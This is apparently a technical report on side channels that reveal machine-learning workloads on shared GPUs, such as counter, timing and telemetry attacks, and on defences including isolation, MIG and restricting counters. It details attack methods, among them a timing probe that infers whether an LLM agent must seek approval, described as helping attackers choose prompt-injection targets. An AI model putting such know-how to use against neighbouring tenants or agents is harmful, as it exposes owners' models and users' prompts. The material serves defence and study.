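# Isolation and access restriction as defences against side-channel inference of machine-learning workloads

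## Shared machines, side channels and the two kinds of defence

A side channel is a measurable by-product of computation, such as its running time, memory use or power use, from which an observer can infer something about the computation. Side channels matter for machine learning because neural networks mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are so expensive that data centres often put several customers on one chip to keep it busy. The customers cannot read one another's memory, but each customer's work affects the shared hardware in ways the others may be able to measure.

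Suppose two customers share one GPU. The first serves a private language model. Its design may be a common one, but the customer has told nobody which design it is or what people ask it. The second has an ordinary account and runs a small program that can query how much of the GPU's memory is free, since any program may need this figure before placing data on the GPU. The program queries it thousands of times a second and records the results. Free memory falls in steps while the first customer's model loads, and the size and timing of the steps depend on the model. If the second customer has already made labelled recordings of free memory while running well-known models on a similar GPU, they can look for the one that fits best, a technique called fingerprinting.

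Both customers are tenants. The one whose workload leaks is the victim, and the one who infers it is the attacker. The attacker here is also unprivileged, meaning it has an ordinary user's rights and no administrator (root) access. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that the free-memory figure alone can reveal which website a victim's browser is displaying. Browsers use the GPU to draw pages, and the attack program told the front pages of 200 websites apart with about 90% accuracy (59% precision with the browser's default settings).

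### Why a neural network leaves a repeatable trace

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard routine of a program that uses an NVIDIA GPU. The program reserves memory on the GPU, copies data there from main memory, launches one or more kernels (functions that run on the GPU), copies the results back and releases the memory. With a trained network, much of the copied data is the weights, the numbers learned in training. The layers then run, one or several kernels at a time. *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, 2022) divides image classification into three stages: loading the image, loading the model with its weights, and passing the image through the model. The network's design determines the order of the layers, so the pattern of memory use recurs from run to run, even when a faster or slower machine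 compresses or stretches it. Networks with the same basic design, such as the various sizes of ResNet or of VGG, form a model family and tend to have similar patterns.

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the trace depends on the model rather than on the training data. An unprivileged neighbour guessed which of 20 image models was training on the same GPU, and the test was repeated with a different set of training images. Changing the images hardly affected the F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and is 100% at best. It averaged 94.80% with one set and 94.00% with the other.

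Part of a language model's execution does vary with the request. The model first processes the prompt, in a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, in a phase called decode. Gu and colleagues found that the timing pattern of kernel launches differs between the two phases and from one model to another. An observer who can detect the launches can therefore identify the model, then estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer from the length of each phase.

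### What an attacker wants, and why the owner minds

The least detailed secret is the model family. A shared GPU can also leak details of the model's design, among which *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, lists the sequence of layers, their input and output dimensions and the types of operation. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues inferred the number of neurons in the input layer of a small benchmark network with 88.6% precision.

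Owners often treat such details as trade secrets. The details also help attackers make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model answer wrongly. An attacker who has no direct access to the victim's model prepares these on a substitute, and they work better on the victim's model if the substitute comes from the same family. Patwari and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet image classifier that normally got about 83% of its answers right. Images prepared on other families, or on mixed sets of models, reduced its accuracy to between 51% and 64%, while images prepared on the DenseNet family reduced it to 28%. The DenseNet set included the victim's exact architecture, so this result somewhat overstates how well an attacker who knows only the family would do. For transformers, the design behind current language models, *Energon*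 (2025) reports an average success rate above 93% for adversarial attacks that use architectural details obtained through a side channel.

Side channels can also reveal information about the people who use a model. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, estimated, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, how many tokens a neighbour's language model was processing. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, inferred the length of the model's answer and used it to infer whether the model had refused the request. An attacker who detects a refusal learns that somebody sent a prompt the model treated as forbidden. Balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for refusals and for answers, where chance is 50%) reached 95.5%, but only for models whose refusals are reliably shorter than their answers.

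Side channels can also leak personal attributes. Recommendation systems keep large tables with an entry for each item, such as a film, and look up the entries for those a user has chosen. *LAORAM* (2021) points out that anyone who sees which entries the program fetches can learn the user's taste in films or, from other tables, their political affiliation. The paper makes this point to argue for a defence and does not demonstrate an attack on a GPU, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements of prompt and answer length.

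### Three sources of leakage

Naghibijouybari and colleagues named three sources of information that a GPU attacker can use: its own timing measurements, the hardware's performance counters, and the interface that reports free memory. Later attacks fit the same scheme if the third source is expanded to include all the totals a system reports about itself.

When two programs use the same component, one slows the other down. A program can detect this slowdown, called contention, by timing its own work, which requires no special permission. By default, tenants on an NVIDIA GPU take turns running (time slicing), which gives an attacker an even simpler signal. Kim and colleagues timed a nearly empty task that was slightly too long for a single turn, so the measured time included the victim's turn in the middle. From a series of these measurements, they could tell how long the victim held the GPU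 each time. Other programs running on the GPU make the signal worse. With a fixed number of them in the background, the F1 score averaged 85.87%, and when the number varied a lot, it fell as low as 50.16%.

A performance counter is a hardware register that counts events such as memory accesses, so that programmers can tune their code. The GPUs that Naghibijouybari and colleagues examined showed each program only the events of its own kernels, but the attacker's count of cache misses still rose when the victim's data pushed the attacker's data out of a shared cache. An attacker can learn more from counters than from a clock, since counters distinguish memory traffic from arithmetic and one cache from another. Counters are also easier to restrict, and NVIDIA has let administrators block ordinary users from reading them since 2019.

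System-wide statistics are totals for a whole machine or device, such as memory in use, with no breakdown by program. Some are telemetry, a device's readings of its own use, memory, power, temperature, clock speed and traffic. Programs read an NVIDIA GPU's telemetry through NVML, the company's management library, which the nvidia-smi tool also uses. The attacker only has to read these statistics, without running anything on the GPU beside the victim or slowing the victim down. Patwari and colleagues noted that many systems already hide each program's figures from other users, so they used totals, which avoid that restriction. On NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, the totals were enough to identify the model family.

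The rest of this report does not cover probes attached to the hardware or the observation of network traffic, because neither separating tenants nor restricting access to software readings prevents them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that attached probes can sample a GPU's current draw millions of times a second.

### Where the attacker sits

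What an attacker can time or read depends on its position relative to the victim. Five positions recur in the literature.

- Another account on the same machine. Attacker and victim share the operating system, the devices and every statistic that the system shows to all users.
- A container, a packaged environment with its own view of files and processes. Containers on one machine still share the GPU driver, the software through which programs reach the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues exploited that shared driver on NVIDIA's GH200 chip, although each tenant had its own hardware partition.
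- A virtual machine on the same GPU. It has its own operating system and driver, and NVIDIA's virtual GPUs keep the tenants' memory addresses and execution apart, as Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, explain. In 2026 Jin, Guo and Zhang nonetheless carried out two attacks between virtual machines through a shared cache of address translations.
- A virtual machine on the same server with a GPU of its own. The tenants no longer share a GPU, but they may share main memory and the links between GPUs.
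- The machine's operator, who has administrator rights over everything beneath the tenants. The usual assumption for Intel's SGX, a hardware protection for programs on CPUs, is that this attacker controls the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines).

A defence can stop one kind of attacker and fail against another, and the one it stops may be the one that seems stronger. *NVBleed* (2025) studies NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and describes two such attackers. An ordinary user on the same machine as the victim can time the delays on a shared link, but can read the link's counters only if the administrator has not installed the driver version that blocks access to them. The timing attack fails from a separate virtual machine, because the attacker cannot create contention with the victim. However, this attacker administers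 its own virtual machine, so it can revert to an older driver there and read the counters, whatever driver the victim uses.

A dispute about *PAGE404* also concerns the attacker's position. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not regard their finding as a security issue, since the leakage was coarse and tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers answered that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection, and they seem to be right. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is fairer, as the attack recovers the model's identity and the prompt's length but none of the text, though an owner may want to keep the identity and length private too.

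### Isolation, access restriction and the scope of a reading

With isolation, the provider gives each tenant separate resources, so that the victim's work no longer disturbs anything the attacker uses. Each tenant can get a partition of one GPU, a whole GPU or a whole server. NVIDIA's version of partitioning is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each partition its own compute units and memory. When the attacker is the operator, the corresponding measure is confidential computing, hardware protection that encrypts a workload's memory and prevents the operator from reading it.

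With access restriction, users still share the machine, but an administrator blocks ordinary users from reading counters, memory totals or telemetry. This restriction cannot protect against the operator, who decides what to block.

Both defences have drawbacks. Naghibijouybari and colleagues thought it probably impractical to give every program its own GPU, and they observed that honest programs use the memory and counter interfaces to tune their performance. Isolation also protects only the components that somebody thought to separate, and access restriction cannot easily stop a program from timing its own work. Song and colleagues tested an attack against both defences together, with attacker and victim on separate GPUs and the counters closed. The attacker timed its own reads from main memory, which the victim's transfers slowed down, and its estimates ranked the victim's answers by length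 almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). The attack needs a model that keeps writing to main memory, and the complete version worked on about two thirds of fresh victim processes.

An attacker can get past both defences by using the clock or by reading totals. The scope of a reading is how much of the machine it covers, which may be one program, one partition, one device or the whole machine. A reading is a danger when its scope is wider than the reader's own share of the machine.

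| Scope | Example | Who can see it without learning about others |
|---|---|---|
| One program | Memory that a program has reserved | The tenant who runs the program |
| One partition | Memory in use in a MIG partition | A tenant who has the partition alone |
| One device | Free memory on a GPU, power draw of its board | A tenant who has the whole GPU |
| Whole machine | Main memory in use | A tenant who has the whole server |

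For a quantity that adds up across programs, such as memory, the total at time *t* is *R*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) + *v*(*t*) + *b*(*t*), where *a* is the attacker's own use, *v* the victim's and *b* everybody else's. The attacker knows *a* and subtracts it. If *b* is small or steady, the remainder closely follows the victim's use, so hiding the figures for each program achieves little.

Isolation can leave the same gap. Dividing a GPU gives each tenant a smaller share, so a reading that still covers the whole device includes more hardware outside that share. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program confined to one MIG partition of an NVIDIA A100 could read the power draw of the entire board. The signal it picked up came from a controlled replay in the neighbouring partition, not a running model.

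A reading can reflect activity outside its documented scope. The 2018 counters nominally covered one program, but a neighbour's use of the cache changed them. Song and colleagues timed the attacker's reads from its own memory, and those times still depended on every tenant whose traffic passed through the same memory controller. A defender therefore has to find out whose activity affects a reading.

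## Closing GPU performance counters to ordinary users

Performance counters are an obvious place to start restricting access, because NVIDIA's driver has a setting for this and most programs don't need the counters. NVIDIA added the setting in response to *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari et al., 2018), in which the attacker read only its own counters.

### How a program's own counters revealed its neighbour

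On an ordinary processor, an attacker can often watch one small part of a cache and tell when the victim has used it. This is much harder on a GPU because thousands of threads share fairly small caches, so a single cache miss could have almost any cause. Naghibijouybari and colleagues therefore looked for aggregate measures. They used the amount of free memory to recognise websites and to time a user's keystrokes in a password box, and they used performance counters to attack a neural network.

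The victim in that experiment was a small program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks, that trains a network by back-propagation (the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors). Victim and attacker ran under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets kernels from several programs run on a GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. The attacker kept threads on every one of the GPU's processor blocks, continually using the caches, arithmetic units and memory. The size of the victim's input layer determined how heavily the victim used the same components. Heavier use made the attacker's threads miss the cache or wait more often, and the attacker's counters recorded those misses and waits.

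The researchers varied the input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. They reduced each counter's readings to a few summary statistics and trained three simple classifiers on them. The best classifier had a precision of 88.6% and a recall (the share of each size's runs that it found) of 86.3%. The most informative counters included writes to the GPU's memory, cache throughput and stalled instructions. The most informative statistics were the mean, the spread and two measures of the distribution's shape, none of which depends on the order in which the attacker took the readings.

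This is weak evidence that somebody could steal a model. The attack recovered the width of one layer in a benchmark program, and the attacker had already recorded every size it might have to recognise. The published figures come from one desktop card, the GeForce GTX 745, although the team confirmed the same sources of leakage on two other NVIDIA GPUs.

A second experiment gives a stronger reason to close the counters, at least when the victim is browsing the web. The attacker again read its own counters, this time while the victim visited the front pages of 200 websites, and identified the sites with 93.0% precision. With the browser's default settings, precision was still about 91%, compared with 59% for the free-memory attack.

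### NVIDIA's fix and the two severity scores

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, which published a notice on 9 November 2018. The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-6260 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. NVIDIA (2018) defined it as a side channel "exposed by the GPU performance counters". Both the definition and the fix covered only one of the study's three sources of leakage, so ordinary programs could still query free memory and time their own work.

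NVIDIA released the corrected drivers with its *Security Bulletin* (2019), dated 22 February. Naked Security reported that users who installed them also had to change settings by hand in NVIDIA's control panel to complete the fix. The restriction has since become the default. On Linux, only root and users with a particular administrative right can read the counters unless an administrator accepts the risk, according to *Chapter 9. Known Issues* in NVIDIA's driver documentation. NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* gives the same default for Windows.

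NVIDIA rated the flaw 2.2 out of 10 (low). Public databases rate it 5.5 (medium), including INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), an entry in the catalogue kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Both scores use version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a number from a handful of judgements about a flaw. NVIDIA's notice lists the judgements behind its score, and Rapid7's *CVE-2018-6260* lists those behind the 5.5. On both lists, the attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine and cannot alter data or interrupt service, but the lists differ on three points.

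| Judgement | NVIDIA | Public databases |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Action by another user | Required | Not required |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Score | 2.2 | 5.5 |

For a flaw of this type, which affects only confidentiality, the CVSS formula is

score = 6.42 × *C* + 8.22 × *V* × *D* × *P* × *U*, rounded up to one decimal place.

Here *C* is the loss of confidentiality, *V* the attacker's location, *D* the difficulty of the attack, *P* the rights the attacker needs and *U* action by another user. NVIDIA and the databases both have *V* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.62. NVIDIA's other choices correspond to *C* = 0.22, *D* = 0.44 and *U* = 0.62, which give 1.412 + 0.765 = 2.177. The databases' choices correspond to *C* = 0.56, *D* = 0.77 and *U* = 0.85, which give 3.595 + 1.835 = 5.430. About two thirds of the gap comes from the difference in *C*.

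That judgement probably comes from the wording of the catalogue entry, which mentions possible "access to application data processed on the GPU". Anyone scoring the flaw from this sentence alone would reasonably assume that the attacker can read the data. The study's attacks using the counters revealed which website a victim was viewing and how wide a layer was, so NVIDIA's "low" fits the evidence better. NVIDIA also has good reason to rate the attack as difficult, since the attacker must share a GPU with the victim and record comparable workloads beforehand. Its claim that another user must act is weaker, because a tenant training a network would have done so anyway. Changing that one judgement raises NVIDIA's score to 2.5, which is still low. Neither score measures what the secret is worth to its owner, and a company that treats its architecture as a trade secret may have more to lose than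 either suggests.

Other suppliers distributed the fix under different version numbers. Foss's *Security Bulletin*, which IBM published in March 2019, repeated NVIDIA's score and listed 410.104 as the corrected Linux driver. NVIDIA tells developers to expect the restriction from version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. An administrator who relies on version numbers could therefore misjudge whether a machine has the restriction, so checking the setting itself is safer.

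### Setting the restriction and checking it

On Linux, the long-standing method is to add a configuration file that sets the driver option `NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers` to 1, then reboot, since the driver reads the option when it loads. If the system loads the driver from a prepared start-up image, the administrator may also have to rebuild that image before the change takes effect. On Windows, the setting is in the NVIDIA App, under the developer options. In older installations it is in the NVIDIA Control Panel, where the administrator may first have to make the developer menu visible, as NVIDIA's *To disable access to GPU performance counters for non admin users* explains.

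To check a Linux machine, the administrator looks in `/proc/driver/nvidia/params` for the line `RmProfilingAdminOnly`. A value of 1 means the restriction is on. Trying to read the counters from an ordinary account is also a useful check. *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a support page from the cloud provider Crusoe, shows that on a restricted H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the profiling tool detects the GPU and then stops with the error `ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM`.

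Since driver generation R610, the value in that file is no longer enough to determine whether ordinary users have access. NVIDIA has introduced separate permissions that an administrator can give to one user or one group, and it plans to remove the older option in a future release. The value in the file does not reflect these permissions, so it can be 1 while some ordinary users have access. If the older option is 0, every user has full access whatever the new permissions are. An administrator therefore has to check both the value and who can read the three device files that represent the new permissions.

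The permissions differ in scope:

- `profiler-context` allows a user to profile within the user's own context, the GPU's equivalent of a program's private workspace.
- `profiler-device` adds readings for the whole device.
- `trace-device` allows a user to record hardware events across the whole device.

The `profiler-context` permission covers only the user's own work, but Naghibijouybari's 2018 attack also needed only the counters of the attacker's own kernels. Nobody appears to have published a test of that attack under the new permission. Until somebody does, an administrator should assume that `profiler-context` can expose a neighbour on a shared GPU. The permissions also apply to the whole machine, so a developer with access to one private GPU and one shared GPU can profile both or neither.

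The restriction exempts anyone with the Linux capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and, since driver generation R565, anyone with the narrower `CAP_PERFMON`. An administrator who starts a container with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, perhaps for an unrelated reason, reopens the counters to whoever uses that container. The test from an ordinary account on the host will not detect this, so the administrator has to repeat it inside each kind of container that tenants receive.

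### What developers lose

The restriction stops ordinary users from using NVIDIA's main tools for tuning GPU code, Nsight Compute and Nsight Graphics, along with CUPTI, the library through which other programs read the counters. It also affects other companies' tools. Linaro's *Known issues and limitations* warns users of its profiler that recent NVIDIA drivers may limit GPU profiling to administrators.

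The obvious ways to let developers use the counters grant too much access. A developer with administrator rights can do far more than read counters, and setting the old option to 0 opens the counters to every tenant on the machine. The instructions on Crusoe's page set it to 0, which is reasonable on a machine with a single tenant. If several tenants share a GPU, the R610 permissions are a better compromise, because the administrator can open the counters to one developer for a while and then close them again. The operator could also keep a separate machine for profiling and give it to one tenant at a time, because a tenant with a whole GPU can learn little about anyone else from the counters, apart from those on links between GPUs.

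The inconvenience is still worth accepting on shared machines, because the counters can now expose more sensitive information than the width of a layer. Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks (the experts) and the model selects a few of them for each token. According to Fu and colleagues, the 2025 study *MoEcho* showed that the load on the experts reveals information about users' prompts and answers, and GPU performance counters were one of the channels it used.

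### An old driver in a virtual machine

A year after the fix, *Leaky DNN* (2020) presented a way around it. According to Kim and colleagues, the victim trained networks in one virtual machine while the attacker worked in another that shared the GPU. The attacker downgraded the graphics driver in their own virtual machine to a version from before the fix, which made the counters readable again.

The full title of *Leaky DNN* names the GPU's switching between tenants as the side channel. The mechanism is presumably much like the one from 2018, except that the victim displaces the attacker's cached data during its own turn, and the attacker's counters register the extra memory traffic on the attacker's next turn. The attacker could also read the counters more often by fitting its work to the GPU's turns. The attack combined these readings with TensorFlow's timeline profiler, which records when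 each of a network's operations runs and would let an attacker label its own practice runs. It inferred hyperparameters (the settings a designer chooses for a network) well beyond the width of one layer, for three models in training: a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers) and the image classifiers ZFNet and VGG16.

The attack worked because the attacker, as administrator of its own virtual machine, controlled the driver. *NVBleed* later exploited the same weakness on the links between GPUs. In principle, an attacker may not need an old driver, since the restriction exempts administrators. Whether the counters then reflect a neighbour's work depends on what the provider's virtualisation software lets through. A provider that rents out virtual machines on shared GPUs therefore has to enforce the restriction beneath them, where tenants cannot change it. Checking a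 guest's settings at delivery proves very little, because the tenant can change them later.

### An attack that needs only a clock

Even if nobody can undo the restriction on counters, the third source of leakage identified in 2018 remains. Naghibijouybari and colleagues noted that when two programs take turns on a GPU, timing reveals how long the victim's kernel ran, but they did not build their neural-network attack on it. Kim and colleagues did in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, where the attacker reads no counters and needs no contention for a cache or any other particular component.

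NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how long a turn lasts, so the researchers measured it. They ran an empty loop on the GPU, first alone and then beside a program that repeated a fixed piece of work, and gradually made the loop longer. Up to about 2.0 milliseconds, the loop took the same time in both cases. From 2.1 milliseconds, it took about 2 milliseconds longer beside the other program, and the delay grew by a similar amount each time the loop outlasted another turn. They concluded that a program runs for at most about 2 milliseconds before the GPU switches to the next one.

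With this limit known, the researchers could make the loop just long enough to span one of the victim's turns. The measured time is

*T* = *L* + *v* + *o*,

where *L* is the length of the loop when it runs alone, *v* the length of the victim's turn and *o* an overhead of about 0.2 milliseconds. In one test, a loop of 2.5 milliseconds beside a task of 0.5 milliseconds took about 3.2 milliseconds. *L* and *o* hardly change, so differences in *T* come from the victim. The method is less precise when the victim's kernels exceed the limit, since the GPU then splits them and the attacker may catch either a full turn or the remainder.

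On one of the GPU generations that the team tested, the GPU's own cycle counter stops while another program is running, so it misses the interval the attacker wants to measure. But CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, gives ordinary programs timing functions that include that interval. Their resolution is half a microsecond, and the longest turn lasts several thousand times that.

Training a network produces a recurring pattern of long and short turns. For example, VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern takes visibly longer to repeat. The researchers trained a classifier on such patterns from 20 models in the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families and tested it on three consumer GPUs. The classifier needed the trace of a single pass through 4,000 training images.

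| GPU | Generation | F1 score, same images | F1 score, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing (2018) | 94.90% | 94.04% |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere (2020) | 93.73% | 93.53% |
| RTX 4090 | Ada Lovelace (2022) | 95.75% | 94.43% |

All three generations had the same time-slice limit, although their drivers dated from 2021 to 2025. The researchers expect AMD and Intel GPUs to be vulnerable too, since both use time slicing, but did not test any.

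These are strong results for a short list of known models on a quiet machine. Background programs weaken the signal, mainly when their number has changed since the attacker made its reference recordings. The researchers suggest that an attacker could adapt by using nvidia-smi to estimate the current load. Telemetry that remains open could therefore help an attack that does not otherwise use it. The study also covers only image models in training, so it does not show how well the method would identify a language model answering requests.

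MPS runs programs side by side instead of making them take turns. In the team's test, this removed the signal between two computing programs but did not protect a web browser, whose graphics work cannot run under MPS and so still takes turns with everything else. The attack identified 93.56% of visits to 200 websites with MPS on, against 92.11% with it off. MPS would also leave two tenants who only compute exposed to a different attack, since Naghibijouybari's attack on the neural network depended on the two programs running side by side.

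### Inferring an agent's instructions from its timing

In *PolicySniff*, Fu and colleagues used the same probe to look for a much smaller difference, between agents told to ask for approval before an important action and agents told to go ahead. Agents are language models that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or deleting files, and these instructions come from their operators. An attacker who plans to plant malicious instructions in a web page or document would like to know which agents go ahead without asking.

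The victim was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, running on software that executes each selected expert separately, so the amount of work depends on which experts the model selects. The two versions of the rule had the same length, and the model had processed and stored the rule before the measurement began. During the measurement, it processed only a task description, which was identical in both cases. The stored rule still influenced which experts handled that description, and this changed the running time. In one experiment, requests under the cautious rule finished 82.6 milliseconds sooner on average.

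The attacker ran the same model under both rules, recorded the timing for each task and assigned the victim to the rule whose timings matched more closely. In the largest experiment, balanced accuracy was 94.17% on tasks that nobody had approved in advance. On tasks for which the model gave the same answer under both rules, the attack still identified the correct rule in 88.82% of cases.

This attacker knows in advance the wording of both rules, the exact task and the order of the requests. It also has a copy of the model, and no third tenant interferes. A real operator may well use a rule the attacker has never seen. The result is best taken as evidence of how small a difference time slicing can expose under favourable conditions.

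The probe also slows the victim down. A typical request took 2.5 seconds without it and 11.8 seconds while the attacker probed continuously. With a 1-millisecond pause between measurements, the request took 7.5 seconds and accuracy was 93.75%. With a 5-millisecond pause, it took 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.50%. An operator who monitors response times may therefore notice something wrong when an attacker probes often enough to get a reliable answer.

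### Defences against a timing neighbour

Kim and colleagues discuss several defences but did not test them. The one most similar to restricting the counters would deny ordinary programs CUDA's timing functions or make those functions less precise. The researchers doubt that this would stay effective, since the GPU would keep switching between tenants in the same way and attackers could find another clock. Their doubt seems justified, because each tenant's turn lasts up to 2 milliseconds, and a program can probably distinguish intervals of that size with an ordinary processor clock.

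The probe is also hard to detect because existing detectors look for unusual numbers of hardware events, such as cache misses, and an empty loop causes hardly any. The researchers suggest looking for repeated launches of the same tiny task. The slowdown that Fu and colleagues measured may also help reveal the probe, though a legitimate heavy workload slows other users on a time-sliced GPU too.

A provider could also change how the GPU allocates turns. The probe works because the attacker knows the limit, and NVIDIA's software for vehicle computers already allows three different limits according to priority. Changing the limit while programs are running would spoil the attacker's calibration, at least until the attacker measured it again. A stricter version gives every tenant turns of exactly equal length, and the researchers point to a time-slicing feature in NVIDIA's add-on for Kubernetes,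 a widely used system for managing containers. But equal turns would hide the victim's activity only if the GPU sat idle whenever the victim finished early, because otherwise the attacker's next turn would start sooner. The idle time would cancel part of the saving that led the provider to share the GPU.

The model's owner can act as well. Fu and colleagues moved the approval rule out of the model's instructions and into a separate program that checked each action after the model proposed it. The model then did identical work under both settings, and the attack's accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.50%, counting cases where the attack gave no answer as errors. This protects one secret in one kind of application, and the neighbour could still try to identify the model. Software that combines the experts into a fixed sequence of kernels may hide more. The team found the same 216 kernel launches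 in each of 360 steps of one such program, but they did not try the attack on it.

The surest defence is to stop tenants from taking turns on the same hardware. When Kim and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA replied that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance. It advised users with sensitive workloads to use MIG or confidential computing so that untrusted programs do not share a GPU. Fu and colleagues tested MIG and found that a timing program in a neighbouring partition detected no activity from the victim, and neither did one on a second GPU. The attack worked well inside a single partition, so a provider that divides a GPU but places two tenants in one partition gets no protection from it. MIG is available only on server-grade GPUs, so on consumer cards like the three that Kim and colleagues tested, the provider has to give the whole card to one tenant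 at a time.

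## Restricting system-wide memory and processor statistics

A tenant without GPU access can usually still see how much of a machine's main memory is in use and how busy its processors are. Operating systems give these totals to everyone because ordinary programs rely on them, for instance to decide how much data they can hold in memory. Administrators who worry about privacy have generally hidden the figures for individual programs and left the totals open. This protects very little on a machine that runs one large neural network and little else, because the totals are then close to the network's own usage.

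### Recovering one program from the total

Counting the attacker's own memory use as background shortens the earlier sum for a machine's total to

*G*(*t*) = *B*(*t*) + *V*(*t*),

where *V* is the victim's use and *B* is everything else. The attacker can read only *G*, but if *B* stays steady, it can remove *B* by rescaling the recording so that the lowest reading becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

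*g*(*t*) = (*G*(*t*) − lowest *G*) ÷ (highest *G* − lowest *G*).

A steady background adds the same amount to every reading, so both subtractions remove it. Suppose the victim's memory use goes from 0 to 100, then 400, then 300 megabytes. If everything else uses 1,000 megabytes, the attacker records 1,000, 1,100, 1,400 and 1,300. If everything else uses 3,000 megabytes, the attacker records 3,000, 3,100, 3,400 and 3,300. Both recordings, like the victim's own trace, rescale to 0, 0.25, 1 and 0.75.

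Rescaling also discards the victim's absolute size, so a small network and a large one with the same pattern would look alike. An attacker who wants to keep the size can instead subtract each reading from the next. This also removes a steady background, and it works better than rescaling when the background drifts slowly, since the background hardly changes between two readings a millisecond apart.

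Other programs hide the victim's memory use only when their own use changes. A program that holds 100 gigabytes all day therefore hides none of it, but one that keeps reserving and releasing 50 megabytes can hide a good deal.

### The precedent on phones

Linux publishes statistics through procfs, a set of virtual files under `/proc`. Some files cover a single program and others the whole machine. Android is built on Linux, and for years any app could read the files about other apps. In *ProcHarvester*, Spreitzer, Kirchengast and colleagues (2018) automated the search for leaks in these files. On Android 7, they identified with 96% accuracy which of 100 apps had just started. They also found the first such leaks on Android 8.

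Apple's iOS has no procfs, and since iOS 9 it has also blocked another route by which apps could query other running programs. These restrictions ruled out most of the attacks known from Android. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *OS-level Side Channels without Procfs*, instead used system-wide totals that apps could still read. Their monitoring app ran in the background, disguised as an audio player, and read six figures about 1,000 times a second. Four were memory statistics, including free memory and the number of page faults (occasions when a program needs a block of memory that is not ready for use). The other two were the numbers of bytes sent and received over Wi-Fi.

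The researchers took the differences between successive readings, averaged them in groups of five and replaced each average with one of five letters according to its size. They then counted how often each five-letter "word" occurred and gave the counts to a standard classifier. Counting words avoided the need to line up two recordings exactly in time. The classifier recognised 89.2% of launches across 120 apps. Most statistics used alone gave less than 25%, and the best gave slightly over 40%.

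In response to the findings, Apple made the memory figures refresh less often and rounded the network figures. It could not simply withdraw the totals, because 1,230 of the 7,418 apps that the researchers examined contained the interface for memory figures and 3,955 contained the one for network figures. Zhang and colleagues considered the threat fully addressed.

It was not, as Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *The Danger of Minimum Exposures*, showed in 2023. They searched the interfaces of iOS 16 and found 1,053 figures that might leak something. They then looked for the most informative combination, scoring each one by

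merit = *k* × *r* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1) × *s*),

where *k* is the number of figures, *r* their average correlation with the secret and *s* their average correlation with one another. If the figures all repeat the same information, *s* is 1 and the merit is just *r*, however many figures the attacker collects. If they are unrelated, *s* is 0 and the merit is *r* × √*k*, so seven weak figures are worth about 2.6 times as much as one.

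The search selected seven statistics for recognising apps, and with these the attack reached 94.1% accuracy over 100 apps. The gain came partly from the better choice of statistics and partly from a newer classifier, a neural network designed for data recorded over time. The six statistics used in 2018 gave 78.2% with the new classifier, while the seven new ones gave 55.8% with the old classifier. A vendor that had tested its fix against the 2018 method alone would have greatly overestimated how safe its phones were.

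### Eight families of network on a Jetson board

Patwari and colleagues applied the idea from the iOS study to neural networks on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are used inside products such as cameras and robots. A Jetson's CPU and GPU share one memory, so a single total covers what both use. On a machine whose GPU has its own memory, the main-memory total misses most of what the GPU holds, and an attacker also needs the GPU's free-memory figure.

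The boards come with a monitoring tool called tegrastats. When an ordinary user runs it, tegrastats reports the memory in use, the load on each CPU core and on the GPU, and temperatures. The researchers left out the temperatures because heat lingers from one run to the next. They set the tool to take a reading every millisecond, but it actually took one about every 1.6 milliseconds.

The researchers used pretrained image classifiers from eight families: VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet, MobileNet, Inception and AlexNet. They recorded 400 runs for each family, 3,200 in all, on a Jetson Nano with 4 gigabytes of memory, and kept a fifth of the runs for testing.

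They took the middle eight seconds of each recording, rescaled every statistic to between 0 and 1, and trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting. Theirs has 200 trees for each statistic, uses intervals of the recording rather than single readings, and combines the predictions from the different statistics.

The forest identified the right family 99% of the time using memory, CPU load and GPU load together. Its accuracy was 98.3% with memory alone, 94.2% with GPU load alone and 89.2% with CPU load alone. Accuracy was much lower with shorter recordings, and below three seconds the forest often confused ResNet with DenseNet and the small networks with one another.

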